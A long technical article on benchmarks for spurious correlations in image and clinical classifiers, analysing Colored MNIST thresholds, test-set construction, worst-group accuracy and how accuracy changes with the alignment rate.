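How easily a network learns the intended feature may also affect how much it relies on color. Ahuja and colleagues built similar datasets from pictures of clothing and from simple drawn shapes. On the clothing test set, ERM scored 22.5% and the grayscale control scored 74.7%. On the drawn shapes, ERM scored 10.0% and the control scored 67.0%. Their results for digits fall in between on both measures. Three datasets are too few to establish a pattern, but it makes sense that a network would rely less on color when the intended feature is easier to learn.

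The grayscale scores should be compared with 75%, not 100%. A network that sorts a share s of the digits into the correct half can expect to score 0.25 + 0.5s, because a mistake counts as correct when the label is also wrong. A score of 73.0% therefore means that the network sorted about 96% of the digits correctly. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025) reports a worst-case error of about 0.25 for a classifier that relies on the digit, which is as low as this dataset allows. The 66.9% that Arjovsky and colleagues report for their own method, invariant risk minimization, also looks better when compared with 75%.

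### The 75% threshold

For any level of label noise η, shape matches the final label with probability 1 − η. If color matches it with average probability ρ, the best training rule sides with color when

ρ / (1 − ρ) > (1 − η) / η, which simplifies to ρ > 1 − η.

With 25% label noise, color predicts the label better than shape does if it matches the label more than 75% of the time. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization Analysis via Influence Function* (Ye, Xie and colleagues, 2021) states this condition as a color flip rate below 0.25. Color is also the better predictor when its flip rate is above 0.75, because predicting the opposite of the label the color indicates is then right more than 75% of the time.

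If the flip rates in the two training environments were 0.3 and 0.4, color would match the label 65% of the time on average. When color and shape disagreed, shape would be right about 1.6 times as often as color. The most accurate rule on the training data would therefore follow shape, and it would score 75% both in training and after the reversal. For an ideal learner, raising the color rate from 74% to 76% would cut test accuracy from 75% to 10%, even though the two training sets would look almost the same.

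Creager and colleagues varied the label noise while color matched the label 85% of the time on average. According to the formula, color becomes the better predictor above 15% noise. In their experiments, ERM learned shape when the noise was below 10% and color when it was above 20%, which is consistent with the formula.

ERM still uses color below the threshold. Kamath and colleagues work through a case with 10% label noise and color rates of 80% and 75%. ERM's output has magnitude 0.94 when shape and color agree, and 0.45 with the sign that shape predicts when they disagree. After the color correlation reverses, every prediction keeps its sign and accuracy stays at 90%. However, ERM's loss rises from about 0.15 to 0.28, while the loss of a rule that uses only shape stays at 0.18. A benchmark that reports only accuracy would not show that ERM still depends on color.

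Crossing the threshold can also change which method looks best. Zhang and colleagues made an "inverse" Colored MNIST by adjusting the noise levels so shape predicts the label better than color. ERM, trained on fixed features the researchers had prepared in advance, scored 35.6% on the original test and 71.7% on the inverse one. A competing method, which assumes the second-easiest feature to find is the right one, fell from 70.9% to 51.0%. It had done well on the original because its assumption matched how the benchmark was built.

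### Does the test score show a failure of learning?

In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2020), Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur object to using examples of this kind to explain why ERM fails. They argue that when the intended feature only partly predicts the label, the spurious feature adds information the intended feature lacks, so a classifier has to use it to maximize accuracy. They include Arjovsky and colleagues' work among the explanations that depend on this condition.

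The objection is correct about the pooled training data. A network that scores 10% on the test has learned the best available rule for its training images, but the builder changed the relation between color and label in the test images. More training images of the same kind wouldn't help, and Creager and colleagues note that ERM would focus on color even with infinite data. Shape is the intended feature only because the builder chose it, as in any biased benchmark, and here it is also the weaker predictor in training.

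One reply is that the training data comes in two marked environments, and shape is equally reliable in both while color is not. With 25,000 images per environment, the sampling error in each rate would be around a quarter of a percentage point, so the gap between 80% and 90% for color would be far too large to be chance. ERM merges the environments and loses this information. The benchmark is therefore a reasonable way to test whether a method can use environments to find the stable feature, but a poor way to judge whether ERM learns well from the information it has.

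A second reply is that real labels are noisy too. Arjovsky and colleagues end their paper with a dialogue between two fictional students, who conclude that ERM is especially useful in the "realizable" case, where some available model makes no errors. One student points out that people don't always create a label by looking at the input. The input might be an X-ray and the label the result of a biopsy on the same patient. If the X-ray doesn't fully determine the result, predictions based on even a perfect reading of the tumor's appearance will sometimes be wrong, and another feature could add information.

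This reply works best when the cue depends on the noisy label, as color does in step 3. For example, a biopsy result can lead to treatment, and a later X-ray might show signs of that treatment, so a visible cue could match the result even where the tumor's appearance is misleading. But if an annotator mistakenly labels a cow as a camel, the background in the photograph is still grass. Such errors make both the background and the animal less predictive of the recorded label, and they don't give the background an advantage in the best possible rule.

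*Understanding Domain Generalization* (2024) concludes that when data is limited, label noise increases the effect of spurious correlations on ERM. Methods designed to find stable features resisted noise better in some synthetic settings, but they didn't get better results on real-world data, where ERM combined with data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images) remained competitive. A method that handles noisy labels on Colored MNIST may therefore not do so on other datasets.

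### How clean labels change the test

To rule out label noise as the explanation, Nagarajan and colleagues required the intended feature to predict the label perfectly. They split the digits into the same two halves but left the labels correct. They turned each image into a long list of numbers from which a linear classifier could separate the two halves without error, then added a number for the background color. In the test data, this color always corresponded to the wrong label.

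The classifier's test accuracy still fell steadily as the researchers raised the color's alignment rate in training from 50% to 100%. Whenever that rate was below 100%, shape predicted the label better than color did, so the classifier didn't need color to make up for missing information. The drop in accuracy had to come from how training selects among rules that fit the data.

The labels in the ten-class Colored MNIST are also correct, so label noise can't explain why Nam and colleagues found that networks trained on biased digits did so much worse than one trained on unbiased digits.

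| | Two classes, noisy labels | Ten classes, clean labels |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a perfect shape rule | 75% | 100% |
| Accuracy of the color rule in training | 80% and 90% | 95% to 99.5% in Nam and colleagues' version |
| Best rule for the training data | Color | Shape |
| Marked environments | Two | None |
| ERM with unlimited data | Still follows color | Could learn shape |

*Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) gives the last row some experimental support. It describes a variant of Colored MNIST in which the relation between image and label is the same, or nearly the same, in every environment. ERM's test error on this variant fell from 47.3% with 1,000 training images to 15.8% with 10,000 and 8.2% with 60,000. In the noisy version, more data instead brings ERM closer to the color rule, which has a 90% test error.

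A two-class version of Colored MNIST may not have label noise. *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization* (2025) uses the name Colored-MNIST for a two-class set in which the background color matches the label 99% of the time, and its description mentions no label flips. If the labels are clean, shape is the better predictor by one percentage point, and a failure on this set is more like a failure on the ten-class version than one on Arjovsky and colleagues' dataset.

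## Building the test set: unbiased, conflicting and reversed

A biased benchmark can have different alignment rates in its training and test sets. The training rate, ρ, influences what a model learns, and the test rate, r, determines how much of the model's reliance on the cue shows in its score.

### One identity behind every test

Every test image is either bias-aligned or bias-conflicting. If a share r of the images is aligned, the model's overall accuracy is a weighted average of its accuracy on the two kinds:

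accuracy at r = r × (accuracy on aligned examples) + (1 − r) × (accuracy on conflicting examples)

Suppose a test set has 1,000 images, of which a fraction r = 0.1 are aligned. A model that classifies all 100 aligned images and 450 of the 900 conflicting ones correctly gets 550 right, so its overall accuracy is 0.1 × 100% + 0.9 × 50% = 55%.

The identity is exact for any one test set. It also predicts the score on a second test set if the two accuracies stay the same, which requires the second set to differ only in its proportion of aligned images. The prediction can fail if the second set has messier handwriting or colors the model has never seen.

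The score varies linearly with r between the two accuracies. The table shows this for a task with two equally common classes and correct labels. The mixed classifier follows shape on half of the conflicting images and color on the rest.

| Classifier | Aligned images only | r = 0.95 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.1 | Conflicting images only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Color only | 100% | 95% | 50% | 10% | 0% |
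| Perfect shape rule | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Mixed | 100% | 97.5% | 75% | 55% | 50% |
| Random guessing | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Opposite of the color | 0% | 5% | 50% | 90% | 100% |

Different classifiers can get the same score on a given test. For example, guessing and the mixed classifier both get 50% on conflicting images, even though the mixed classifier has learned a good deal about shape. Their accuracies on aligned images differ. Accuracy changes linearly with r, so if a paper reports both accuracies, readers can work out the score at any other r.

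### What a 99.5% alignment rate hides

Nam and colleagues use two test sets. The unbiased set has the same number of images for every combination of digit and color. With ten digits and ten colors, a tenth of its images are aligned, so r is 0.1. The conflicting set is the unbiased set without those aligned images.

After ordinary training on digits with 99.5% alignment, their network scored 35.34% on the unbiased set and 28.15% on the conflicting set. The identity gives its accuracy on aligned images:

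(0.3534 − 0.9 × 0.2815) / 0.1 ≈ 1.00

The network therefore got essentially every aligned image right, which agrees with the training curves in the paper. On a test set drawn like the training data, it would score

0.995 × 100% + 0.005 × 28.15% ≈ 99.6%.

A network that misclassifies 72% of the digits whose color is associated with a different digit would have an error rate of 0.4% on an ordinary test.

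The same calculation shows a drawback of the repair that Nam and colleagues propose. At this rate, their method scored 63.39% on the unbiased set and 63.49% on the conflicting set, which implies about 62% on aligned images. The method nearly doubled the unbiased score, but on data like the training data it would score about 62%, compared with 99.6% for ordinary training. Whether it is an improvement overall depends on the data the model will be used on.

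Working backward like this magnifies errors. When r is 0.1, a one-point error in the unbiased score shifts the inferred aligned accuracy by ten points, so it is better to publish the aligned accuracy directly.

Readers can also use the identity to find inconsistent results. Nam and colleagues report that, in one of their Corrupted CIFAR-10 experiments, ordinary training at the first of four severity levels reached 35.37% accuracy on the unbiased set and 44.23% on the conflicting set. Conflicting images make up nine tenths of the unbiased set, so the unbiased score should be at least 39.8% even if the model got every aligned image wrong. The two figures can't describe the same models on the same images. They may come from different runs, or one may be a mistake.

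### Choosing between the tests

An unbiased test set is appropriate when the cue will carry no information about the label in use. Nam and colleagues build one by balancing the combinations of label and cue, while Kim and colleagues pick each test image's color at random. The two methods give almost the same result on a large set. With 10,000 digits, random coloring would rarely shift the 35.34% score by more than half a percentage point.

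Unbiased scores are hard to compare across tasks with different numbers of classes, because the share of aligned images differs too. *Correct-N-Contrast* (Zhang, Sohoni and colleagues, 2022) uses five groups of digits and five colors, so on average a fifth of its randomly colored test images are aligned. A model with 100% accuracy on aligned images and 28.15% on conflicting ones would score 64% on an unbiased test with two classes, 43% with five, and 35% with ten.

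A color-only model scores the same as random guessing on any unbiased test. On a reversed test, such as the one in binary Colored MNIST, their scores differ.

A test set of only conflicting images is the most sensitive. If a change in training raises accuracy on conflicting images by 10 points and leaves aligned accuracy unchanged, the score rises by 10 points on a conflicting-only test, 5 on an unbiased two-class test, and 0.05 on a test where 99.5% of images are aligned. An unbiased ten-class test is already 90% conflicting, so its score rises by 9 points, and removing the aligned images would add little sensitivity.

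A model can do well on reversed and conflicting-only tests by using the cue backward. On the binary Colored MNIST test, predicting the opposite of the label associated with the color in training gives 90% accuracy, whereas label noise limits a perfect shape rule to 75%.

Teney and colleagues (2020), in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, found this problem in VQA-CP, a benchmark of questions about images. Its builders split the data so that answers common for one type of question in training are rare for that type in testing. Teney's team wrote a program that picks answers at random based on the first few words of the question, without using the image, and favors answers that were rare in training. On yes/no questions, it scored 83.25%, compared with 42.98% for a trained model and 72.78% for the best published method they list.

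On questions held back from the training data, the ranking reversed: the program scored 55.36% and the trained model scored 79.45%. Teney and colleagues therefore recommend testing the same trained model on both kinds of data. They object to the usual practice of retraining the model on a more balanced dataset before measuring its in-distribution accuracy, because it hides the drop.

Kim and colleagues tested the same models on two sets of dog and cat pictures. A network trained on bright dogs and dark cats scored 74.98% on dark dogs and bright cats, and 92.54% on a general test set. Their description of the general set as free of color bias is doubtful, because in the collection they drew their training sets from, pictures of bright dogs and dark cats outnumber pictures of dark dogs and bright cats by about three to two. If the general set is similar, color is still somewhat useful there.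 The general set's correct labels were also unavailable, so the score on it measures how often the network agreed with another network trained on the whole collection.

Kim and colleagues also tested which answers each color leads to. They made ten test sets, one for each color, and colored every digit in a set the same, so color couldn't help distinguish the digits. The ordinary network still favored certain answers depending on the color. Its error patterns were similar for the colors of the digits 1 and 3, which are both shades of blue-green.

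### Backgrounds in photographs

Builders can make the same tests from photographs by swapping backgrounds. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) cut objects out of pictures in nine broad classes, such as dogs, birds and vehicles, and pasted them onto other backgrounds. Taking the background from another picture of the same class gives an aligned test, taking it from a random class gives an unbiased test, and always taking it from the next class on the list gives a fully reversed test.

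ResNet-50, a standard image network, scored 96.3% on the unedited pictures after training on the same nine classes. It scored 89.9% when the background was replaced with one from the same class, and 75.6% when the new background came from a random class. Xiao and colleagues measure reliance on the background as the difference between these last two scores, which is 14.3 points. The drop from the unedited pictures to random backgrounds is larger, at 20.7 points, but it includes 6.4 points that are lost even when the new background comes from the right class, perhaps because of traces of the cutting and pasting.

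This difference slightly understates the gap between aligned and conflicting images, because a class picked at random from nine will be the right one about one time in nine. The identity gives an accuracy of 73.8% on conflicting images, 16.1 points below the aligned score.

Xiao and colleagues also searched for the most misleading background for each object. For 87.5% of the objects, at least one background made the model predict the background's class. This test is much harsher than average accuracy because a single bad background among thousands counts as a failure.

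### Worst-group accuracy

Averaging over all conflicting images can hide a group on which the model does especially badly. Worst-group accuracy reveals such a group, and it can be far below the average on both CelebA and Waterbirds. For ERM on CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues report an average of 94.8% and a worst-group accuracy of 41.1%. Rare groups hardly affect the average. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the Waterbirds training set, so getting 40% of them wrong lowers average accuracy by less than half a point when the average is weighted by the training proportions.

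Average accuracy can rise while worst-group accuracy falls. When Sagawa and colleagues added a strong penalty on large parameters to ERM, average accuracy on CelebA rose to 95.8% and worst-group accuracy fell to 37.8%. On Waterbirds, stopping ERM after one pass through the training data lowered average accuracy only from 97.3% to 93.8%, but worst-group accuracy dropped from 60.0% to 6.7%. Benchmark results for ERM should therefore be reported with the training settings.

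Accuracy estimates for small groups are noisy. The training set has only 56 images of waterbirds on land, and in a test group of that size, an accuracy of 60% would have a standard error of 6.5 points. Sagawa and colleagues avoid this by placing half of each kind of bird on each background in the test set. They then weight the four group accuracies by the training proportions to estimate average accuracy on the training distribution.

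They can't do this for CelebA, because they can't produce more photographs of blond men. Among 20,000 test photographs with the training proportions, about 170 would show blond men, and an accuracy of 41.1% on those would have a standard error of nearly 4 points. They instead set aside 30% of the data for testing in a sentence-pair task where negation words are the cue, so that the rare groups would be large enough to measure.

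Nam and colleagues use weighting on CelebA for the opposite purpose, to estimate the score on an unbiased test without changing the photographs. They calculate accuracy separately for each of the four groups and take the plain average. For hair color, a model trained the ordinary way scores 70.25% on this measure and 52.52% on the conflicting groups. Weighting removes the imbalance, but the estimate for blond men still comes from few photographs.

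Taking the minimum accuracy over many groups also biases the result downward. Ten digits and ten colors make 100 groups, or 100 images per group in a test set of 10,000. A model that is 90% accurate on every group would typically have a worst-group score of about 82% by chance. Worst-group accuracy is therefore better suited to benchmarks with a few large groups, and average accuracy over conflicting images works better for ten digits in ten colors.

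Variation between training runs adds to the noise. On the climbing pictures in Biased Action Recognition, Nam and colleagues report 59.05% accuracy for ordinary training, with a spread of 17.48 points over three runs. Sampling error on 105 test pictures would account for only about 5 points.

### The control: training the same model on unbiased data

A low score on conflicting images may mean that the model relies on the cue or that the images are hard. The control models that Nam and colleagues trained on unbiased data help distinguish these two explanations. The table compares the controls with models trained at 99% alignment, for digits and for the first version of Corrupted CIFAR-10.

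| Score on the unbiased test | Colored digits | Corrupted CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on biased data | 50.34% | 22.72% |
| Trained on unbiased data | 96.41% | 80.00% |
| Difference | 46.07 points | 57.28 points |

The biased model for damaged photographs does 28 points worse than the one for digits, partly because damaged photographs are harder to classify even without a bias. After using the control to account for this, the loss due to the bias differs by only 11 points.

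The control should get about the same score at every r, because the cue did not help predict the label in its training data. When Xiao and colleagues trained a network on pictures with random backgrounds, its accuracy varied by at most 3.8 points across the five test versions that kept the object. On next-class backgrounds, it scored 22.3 points higher than a network trained on the original pictures. If a control does much worse on conflicting images than on aligned ones, the conflicting images are probably harder for some other reason. For example, a dark bird may be difficult to see against a forest.

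Every type of test, including worst-group accuracy, needs a control model trained on balanced data, because one group may be harder than the others even without a bias. The control and the biased model should also have the same number of training images. Balancing CelebA's four groups would leave 5,548 photographs, so the biased model should be trained on 5,548 photographs with the original bias.

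Removing the cue is an easier control, but it can fail. Kim and colleagues trained networks on grayscale images. This works for digits because MNIST was originally grayscale, but grayscale images of dogs and cats preserve the brightness cue. The grayscale network scored 83.66% on the reversed set and 94.83% on the general one, so it still seems to have relied on brightness.

Another safeguard is to test each object with and without the cue. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) pairs the same-class and random-class pictures of Xiao and colleagues so that the object, its position and its size are the same in both. Any change in the model's answer must then come from the background or from how the object and background were combined.

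### New backgrounds mix two shifts

A test can break the link between cue and label by pairing the training colors with different digits or by using new colors. *OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2021) calls the first change correlation shift and the second diversity shift. The distinction is still in use, for example in *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026).

Let p be the training distribution, q the test distribution, and z a value of the cue. Ye, Li and colleagues define

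diversity shift = ½ ∫ |p(z) − q(z)| dz, over values of z that occur in only one of the two distributions

correlation shift = ½ ∫ √(p(z) q(z)) Σ |p(y | z) − q(y | z)| dz, over values of z that occur in both, with the sum running over the labels y

Both quantities range from 0 to 1. If all the colors are equally common and the exceptions are evenly spread, the correlation shift is the difference between ρ and r. Training at 99.5% alignment and testing on an unbiased ten-color set gives a correlation shift of 0.895 and a diversity shift of 0. Testing on entirely new colors gives a correlation shift of 0 and a diversity shift of 1.

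*When Do Deep Ensembles Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Hidayat, 2026), a bachelor's thesis from Delft University of Technology, compares two kinds of test set. Its training images show black MNIST digits on CIFAR-10 photographs. Each digit has its own set of N backgrounds, with N ranging from 1 to 64, so the background always identifies the digit. One test set reshuffles the training backgrounds among the digits, and the other uses photographs that never appeared in training.

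Hidayat tested single small networks and ensembles that average the predicted probabilities of eight separately trained networks. Each result is an average over 20 runs. The scores below are for four backgrounds per digit.

| | Reshuffled familiar backgrounds | Unseen backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 37.5% | 45.7% |
| Ensemble of eight | 42.1% | 67.6% |
| Gain from the ensemble | 4.6 points | 21.9 points |

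A researcher who tested only on unseen backgrounds would conclude that ensembles help a great deal, but testing only on reshuffled backgrounds would show little benefit. The ensemble's scores on the two tests differ by 25.5 points (95% confidence interval 22.6 to 29.0). A network trained on digits without backgrounds scored about 94%, so the difficulty did not come from the digits themselves.

One plausible explanation is that all eight networks learned the same link between each familiar background and a digit, so they tend to make the same mistake when that background appears with another digit. They haven't linked an unseen background to any digit, so their errors there may differ enough for averaging to cancel some of them. Hidayat cautions that the two tests aren't directly comparable, because unseen backgrounds both remove the misleading cue and make the images unfamiliar.

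For the reshuffled test, the thesis also reports how often the model answers with the digit that the background was paired with in training. With eight backgrounds per digit, this rate fell from 26.9% for a single network to 16.3% for the ensemble, while accuracy rose from 71.3% to 88.4%. The ensemble's two figures add up to 104.7%, so at least 4.7% of the reshuffled images must still have had a background paired with the correct digit. Correct answers on such images count towards both figures, so 16.3% overstates how often the background misled the ensemble.

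Reshuffled cues aren't always harder than new ones. In *Systematic generalisation with group invariant predictions*, Ahmed, Bengio and colleagues (2021) trained networks on colored digits, where the color matched the digit in 80% of the images and varied in the other 20%.

| Colors of the other 20% in training | Familiar colors on the wrong digits | Unseen colors |
|---|---|---|
| Colors not assigned to any digit | 38.72% | 53.26% |
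| Colors assigned to other digits | 97.56% | 85.05% |

In the second row, the training data includes digits in each other's colors, so the network learns to disregard those particular colors. It disregards colors it has never seen less well. The alignment rate was 80% in both cases, so the colors of the training exceptions determined which test was harder.

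## How accuracy changes with the alignment rate

To measure how much a planted cue matters, researchers train the same kind of network several times, raising the alignment rate each time and keeping the test the same. Nam and colleagues did this at four rates, using a small network with three hidden layers for Colored MNIST and ResNet-20, a standard image network, for the first version of Corrupted CIFAR-10. The table shows their results for ordinary training, averaged over three runs. The results are from 2020, so how accuracy declines matters more than the exact scores.

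| Alignment rate | Conflicting digits in training | Digits, unbiased test | Digits, conflicting images only | Digits, data like the training data (calculated) | Photographs, unbiased test | Photographs, conflicting images only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 3,000 | 77.63% | 75.17% | 98.5% | 45.24% | 39.42% |
| 98% | 1,200 | 62.29% | 58.13% | 98.9% | 30.21% | 22.65% |
| 99% | 600 | 50.34% | 44.83% | 99.4% | 22.72% | 14.24% |
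| 99.5% | 300 | 35.34% | 28.15% | 99.6% | 17.93% | 10.50% |

The calculated column comes from the unbiased and conflicting scores, using the identity that relates accuracy on test sets with different shares of aligned images. Nam and colleagues did not publish it. As the alignment rate rises, the network gets worse at recognizing digits, but its score on data like its own training data improves by about a point. A researcher who tested only on such data would rank the four networks in the wrong order.

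The same calculation for the photographs gives 94.7%, 96.7%, 98.2% and 84.4%. The last figure is hard to believe, because it implies that the network misclassified more than 15% of the aligned photographs. A discrepancy of 1.5 percentage points between the two published averages would be enough to produce it.

The decline looks abrupt when plotted against the alignment rate, but much steadier when plotted against the number of conflicting images. On the digits, accuracy falls 15 points between 95% and 98% alignment, and 15 points between 99% and 99.5%. Each halving of the number of conflicting images lowers accuracy by 12 to 15 points. On the photographs, the loss per halving shrinks from 11 points to 5, probably because accuracy is approaching the 10% that a rule based only on the image damage would get.

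### Newer sweeps and other benchmarks

*Signal is Harder to Learn than Bias* (Vandenhirtz, Manduchi and colleagues, 2023) extended the range of alignment rates down to 80%. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (De Moura Matos, Sad Saoud and colleagues, 2026) reports a recent sweep of these rates that includes Biased MNIST, where the cue is the background color. All the scores below come from models trained in the ordinary way and tested on unbiased data.

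| Alignment rate | Colored MNIST, Vandenhirtz and colleagues | Biased MNIST, De Moura Matos and colleagues | Corrupted CIFAR-10, Vandenhirtz and colleagues | Corrupted CIFAR-10, De Moura Matos and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 94.9% | – | 67.6% | – |
| 90% | 91.2% | – | 57.1% | – |
| 95% | 85.5% | – | 46.9% | 47.2% |
| 98% | 73.3% | – | 34.9% | 33.4% |
| 99% | 59.4% | 88.9% | 28.2% | 26.9% |
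| 99.5% | 43.7% | 75.1% | 22.3% | 22.0% |
| 99.7% | – | 66.1% | – | – |

The 2026 results for Corrupted CIFAR-10 are within about four points of the 2020 ones at every rate, even though De Moura Matos and colleagues started from a network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The digit results differ much more. At 99% alignment, ordinary training scores 50%, 59% or 89%, depending on the study. The 89% comes from Biased MNIST, which uses a different cue and network, so the higher score is not surprising. The difference between the two Colored MNIST sweeps is harder to explain. Vandenhirtz and colleagues say their numbers differ from published ones because they also generated a new dataset for each run. But their runs at 99.5% alignment vary by less than a point and differ from the 2020 result by 8 points, so a difference in the network or the coloring seems a more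 likely cause.

An alignment rate of 80% does little harm on Colored MNIST, where the score of 94.9% is close to the 96.4% of the control that Nam and colleagues trained on unbiased digits. Clean-label studies of digits therefore have good reason to use rates of 95% and above, since lower rates leave little for a repair to fix. Ordinary training beat all three repair methods that Vandenhirtz and colleagues tested at 80% and 90%. The method of Nam and colleagues did worst at 80%, with 70.2%. Scores on corrupted photographs are more sensitive, dropping by 10 points between 80% and 90%.

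The choice of rate therefore affects how useful a repair appears. On Colored MNIST, the method by Nam and colleagues beats ordinary training by 8 points at 95% alignment and by 28 points at 99.5%. De Moura Matos and colleagues remove parts of a trained network and train the rest further, which raises accuracy on Biased MNIST by 9 points at 99% alignment and by 30 points at 99.7%.

On Corrupted CIFAR-10, the gain in both studies is largest at 98% (19 and 17 points) and smaller at 95% and 99.5%. At 95%, ordinary training still does fairly well. At 99.5%, only 250 of the 50,000 training images conflict with the bias, so a repair method has few examples to learn from. If a paper tests only one rate, its choice of rate can make the same method look much better or worse.

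### The number of exceptions and their share

Nam and colleagues keep the training set the same size at every alignment rate they test, so lowering the share of conflicting images also lowers their number. Both fall by 90% as the alignment rate rises from 95% to 99.5%. The network might do worse because the aligned images outweigh the conflicting ones, or because there are too few different conflicting images for it to learn the digits' shapes from them.

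Adding one more training set would help separate these explanations. A set of 6,000 digits at 95% alignment has 300 conflicting images, as many as a set of 60,000 at 99.5%, but they make up 5% of the set instead of 0.5%. Comparing these two sets would test the effect of the share with the number fixed, and comparing the small set with 60,000 digits at 95% would test the effect of the number with the share fixed. Neither comparison is perfect, because the total amount of data also differs.

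Some published experiments come close to this design. Lee and colleagues found a gap of 16.6 points between their larger and smaller pools of conflicting images, which shows that the number of different conflicting images matters even when their weight in training stays the same.

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, varied the size of a Colored MNIST training set while keeping the difference between its environments fixed. ERM's out-of-distribution accuracy rose from 69.0% with 500 examples to 90.0% with 2,000. This suggests that the number of conflicting digits matters, but the larger set also contains more aligned digits, and a network can learn something about shape from those too.

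The share of minority examples matters too, but its effect depends on how the builder changes it. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, compared two ways to make minority examples count for more without adding new ones, using models large enough to fit every training example. Removing examples from the majority groups gave low error on the minority groups, but giving the minority examples more weight, the standard approach, did not.

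Sagawa and colleagues attribute this to such models' tendency to learn solutions that require memorizing fewer examples. The models therefore tend to learn a rule based on the cue when it leaves only a few exceptions to memorize. Giving the exceptions extra weight increases the loss for misclassifying them, but a model that has memorized them already classifies them correctly.

An experiment in *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space* (Jain, Lawrence and colleagues, 2022) shows how small the effect of weighting can be. It used 62,030 CelebA photographs for a task of telling old faces from young ones. The selection had four times as many old men as old women and four times as many young women as young men, so the alignment rate was 80%. Doubling the weight of every conflicting photograph (those of old women and young men) raised their share of the total weight from a fifth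 to a third.

| Group | Ordinary training | Conflicting photographs count double |
|---|---|---|
| Young men (conflicting) | 56.8% | 60.0% |
| Old women (conflicting) | 54.2% | 56.9% |
| Young women (aligned) | 91.5% | 89.6% |
| Old men (aligned) | 90.4% | 87.2% |

Doubling the weight raised accuracy by about 3 points on each conflicting group and lowered it by 2 to 3 points on each aligned group. The original network had almost no training errors, so Sagawa and colleagues would expect weighting to have little effect here.

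The same number of conflicting examples can also have different effects in different tasks. The face training set has 12,406 conflicting photographs, four times as many as Colored MNIST has at 95% alignment, but accuracy on conflicting examples is about 20 points lower. Age is harder to judge from a face than a digit is from its shape, and people can disagree about who counts as young. In another sweep, test accuracy fell as Jain and colleagues raised the ratio of aligned to conflicting examples from 1:1 to 8:1, or from 50% to 89% alignment.

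A model can learn a simple intended feature from a very small share of unbiased data. *Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them* (2023) mixed biased and unbiased examples in a synthetic training set of fixed size, for a task that a straight boundary could solve. ERM with resampling learned the correct boundary with only 1% unbiased data, and ordinary ERM also performed well until about 99% of the data was biased.

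With two equally common classes, mixing in 1% unbiased data makes only about 0.5% of the training set conflict with the cue. Networks trained on Colored MNIST fail badly at that share of exceptions, but these models did not. The study changes the number and share of exceptions together, so it doesn't separate their effects, but it rules out any general rate at which ERM starts to fail.

### Why 80% is enough when the labels are noisy

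Binary Colored MNIST has alignment rates of only 80% and 90% in its training environments, but its label noise makes color a better predictor than shape at any rate above 75%. The curve of accuracy against alignment rate should therefore look different for noisy and clean labels. With noisy labels, the best rule for the training data switches from shape to color at 75%, and raising the rate further can reduce accuracy only a little more. With clean labels, shape remains the best rule at every rate below 100%, and accuracy declines gradually.

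In *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings*, Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2021) looked for the switch by varying one setting of binary Colored MNIST at a time. With an average color flip rate of 15%, test accuracy dropped markedly once label noise exceeded 15%. With label noise of 25%, accuracy rose once the color flip rate exceeded 25%. Both turning points match the formula, and they were clearest when the researchers selected models using data from the training environments.

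In *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested several alignment rates above the threshold. On a two-class ColorMNIST based on the design by Arjovsky and colleagues, the worst-group accuracy of ERM was 30.9% at 80% alignment, 7.8% at 90%, 10.1% at 95% and 8.5% at 99%. Nearly all the loss in accuracy occurs by 90%. Accuracy can't fall much further after that, since a pure color rule would score 0% on the worst group.

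At 80% alignment, several repair methods in the same study reached a worst-group accuracy of about 73%, close to the 75% maximum that label noise allows. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) removes that limit by testing on Colored MNIST without label noise. As the share of conflicting examples fell from 20% to 10%, 5% and 1%, the worst-group accuracy of the paper's reweighting method fell from 98.4% to 98.0%, 97.3% and 95.1%. The sweep has no results for ERM, so it shows that the task is still solvable at 99% alignment but not how much the cue harms ordinary training.

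### A planted cue in intensive-care records

In their main experiments, Zhang and colleagues trained models to predict whether a patient would die in hospital, using data from the first 48 hours in intensive care. The 30,680 patients came from hospitals across the United States, and 11.5% of them died. The researchers trained the models on patients from the Midwest, West and Northeast, and tested them on 10,827 patients from the South.

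The researchers planted a cue in each patient's record by adding a copy of the correct answer, which they flipped at a rate that depended on the region. In the strongest setting, the flip rates in the three training regions were 0%, 10% and 20%, for an average alignment rate of 90%. They also tried average alignment rates of 70% and 50%. In every setting, they flipped 90% of the copies in the South, so the cue was usually wrong there.

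They measured performance by AUC, where 0.5 is chance. They tried ten random choices of training settings, and the results depended heavily on which patients they used to pick the best model. They used either held-out patients from the training regions or a separate group of 1,846 patients whose records don't name a region. In that second group, the copy was right half the time and therefore useless.

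| Average alignment rate in training | AUC in the South, model picked on the training regions | AUC in the South, model picked on the separate group |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.305 | 0.678 |
| 70% | 0.694 | 0.697 |
| 50% | 0.865 | 0.865 |
| No copy in the record | 0.879 | 0.871 |

ERM fell below chance only in the strongest setting, perhaps because the copy must be highly aligned to be more informative than the rest of the record. Ranking patients by the copy alone gives an AUC equal to the alignment rate, whatever share of patients die. At 90%, that is slightly above the AUC of about 0.88 achievable from the rest of the record, and at 70% it is far below. A model can combine the two sources, so there is no sharp threshold like the one for red and green digits, but the comparison is similar.

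In the strongest setting, picking the model on the separate group more than doubled the AUC to 0.678, though this result varied considerably between repetitions (standard deviation 0.087). The data and the alignment rate were the same, so a score at a given rate also depends on how the researchers chose the model.

Other training methods had the most room to improve on ERM in the strongest setting. When the researchers selected models using the training regions, the best of the seven alternatives scored 0.400, above ERM's 0.305 but still worse than chance. A model trained on patients from the South scored 0.963, apparently by learning to invert the copy.

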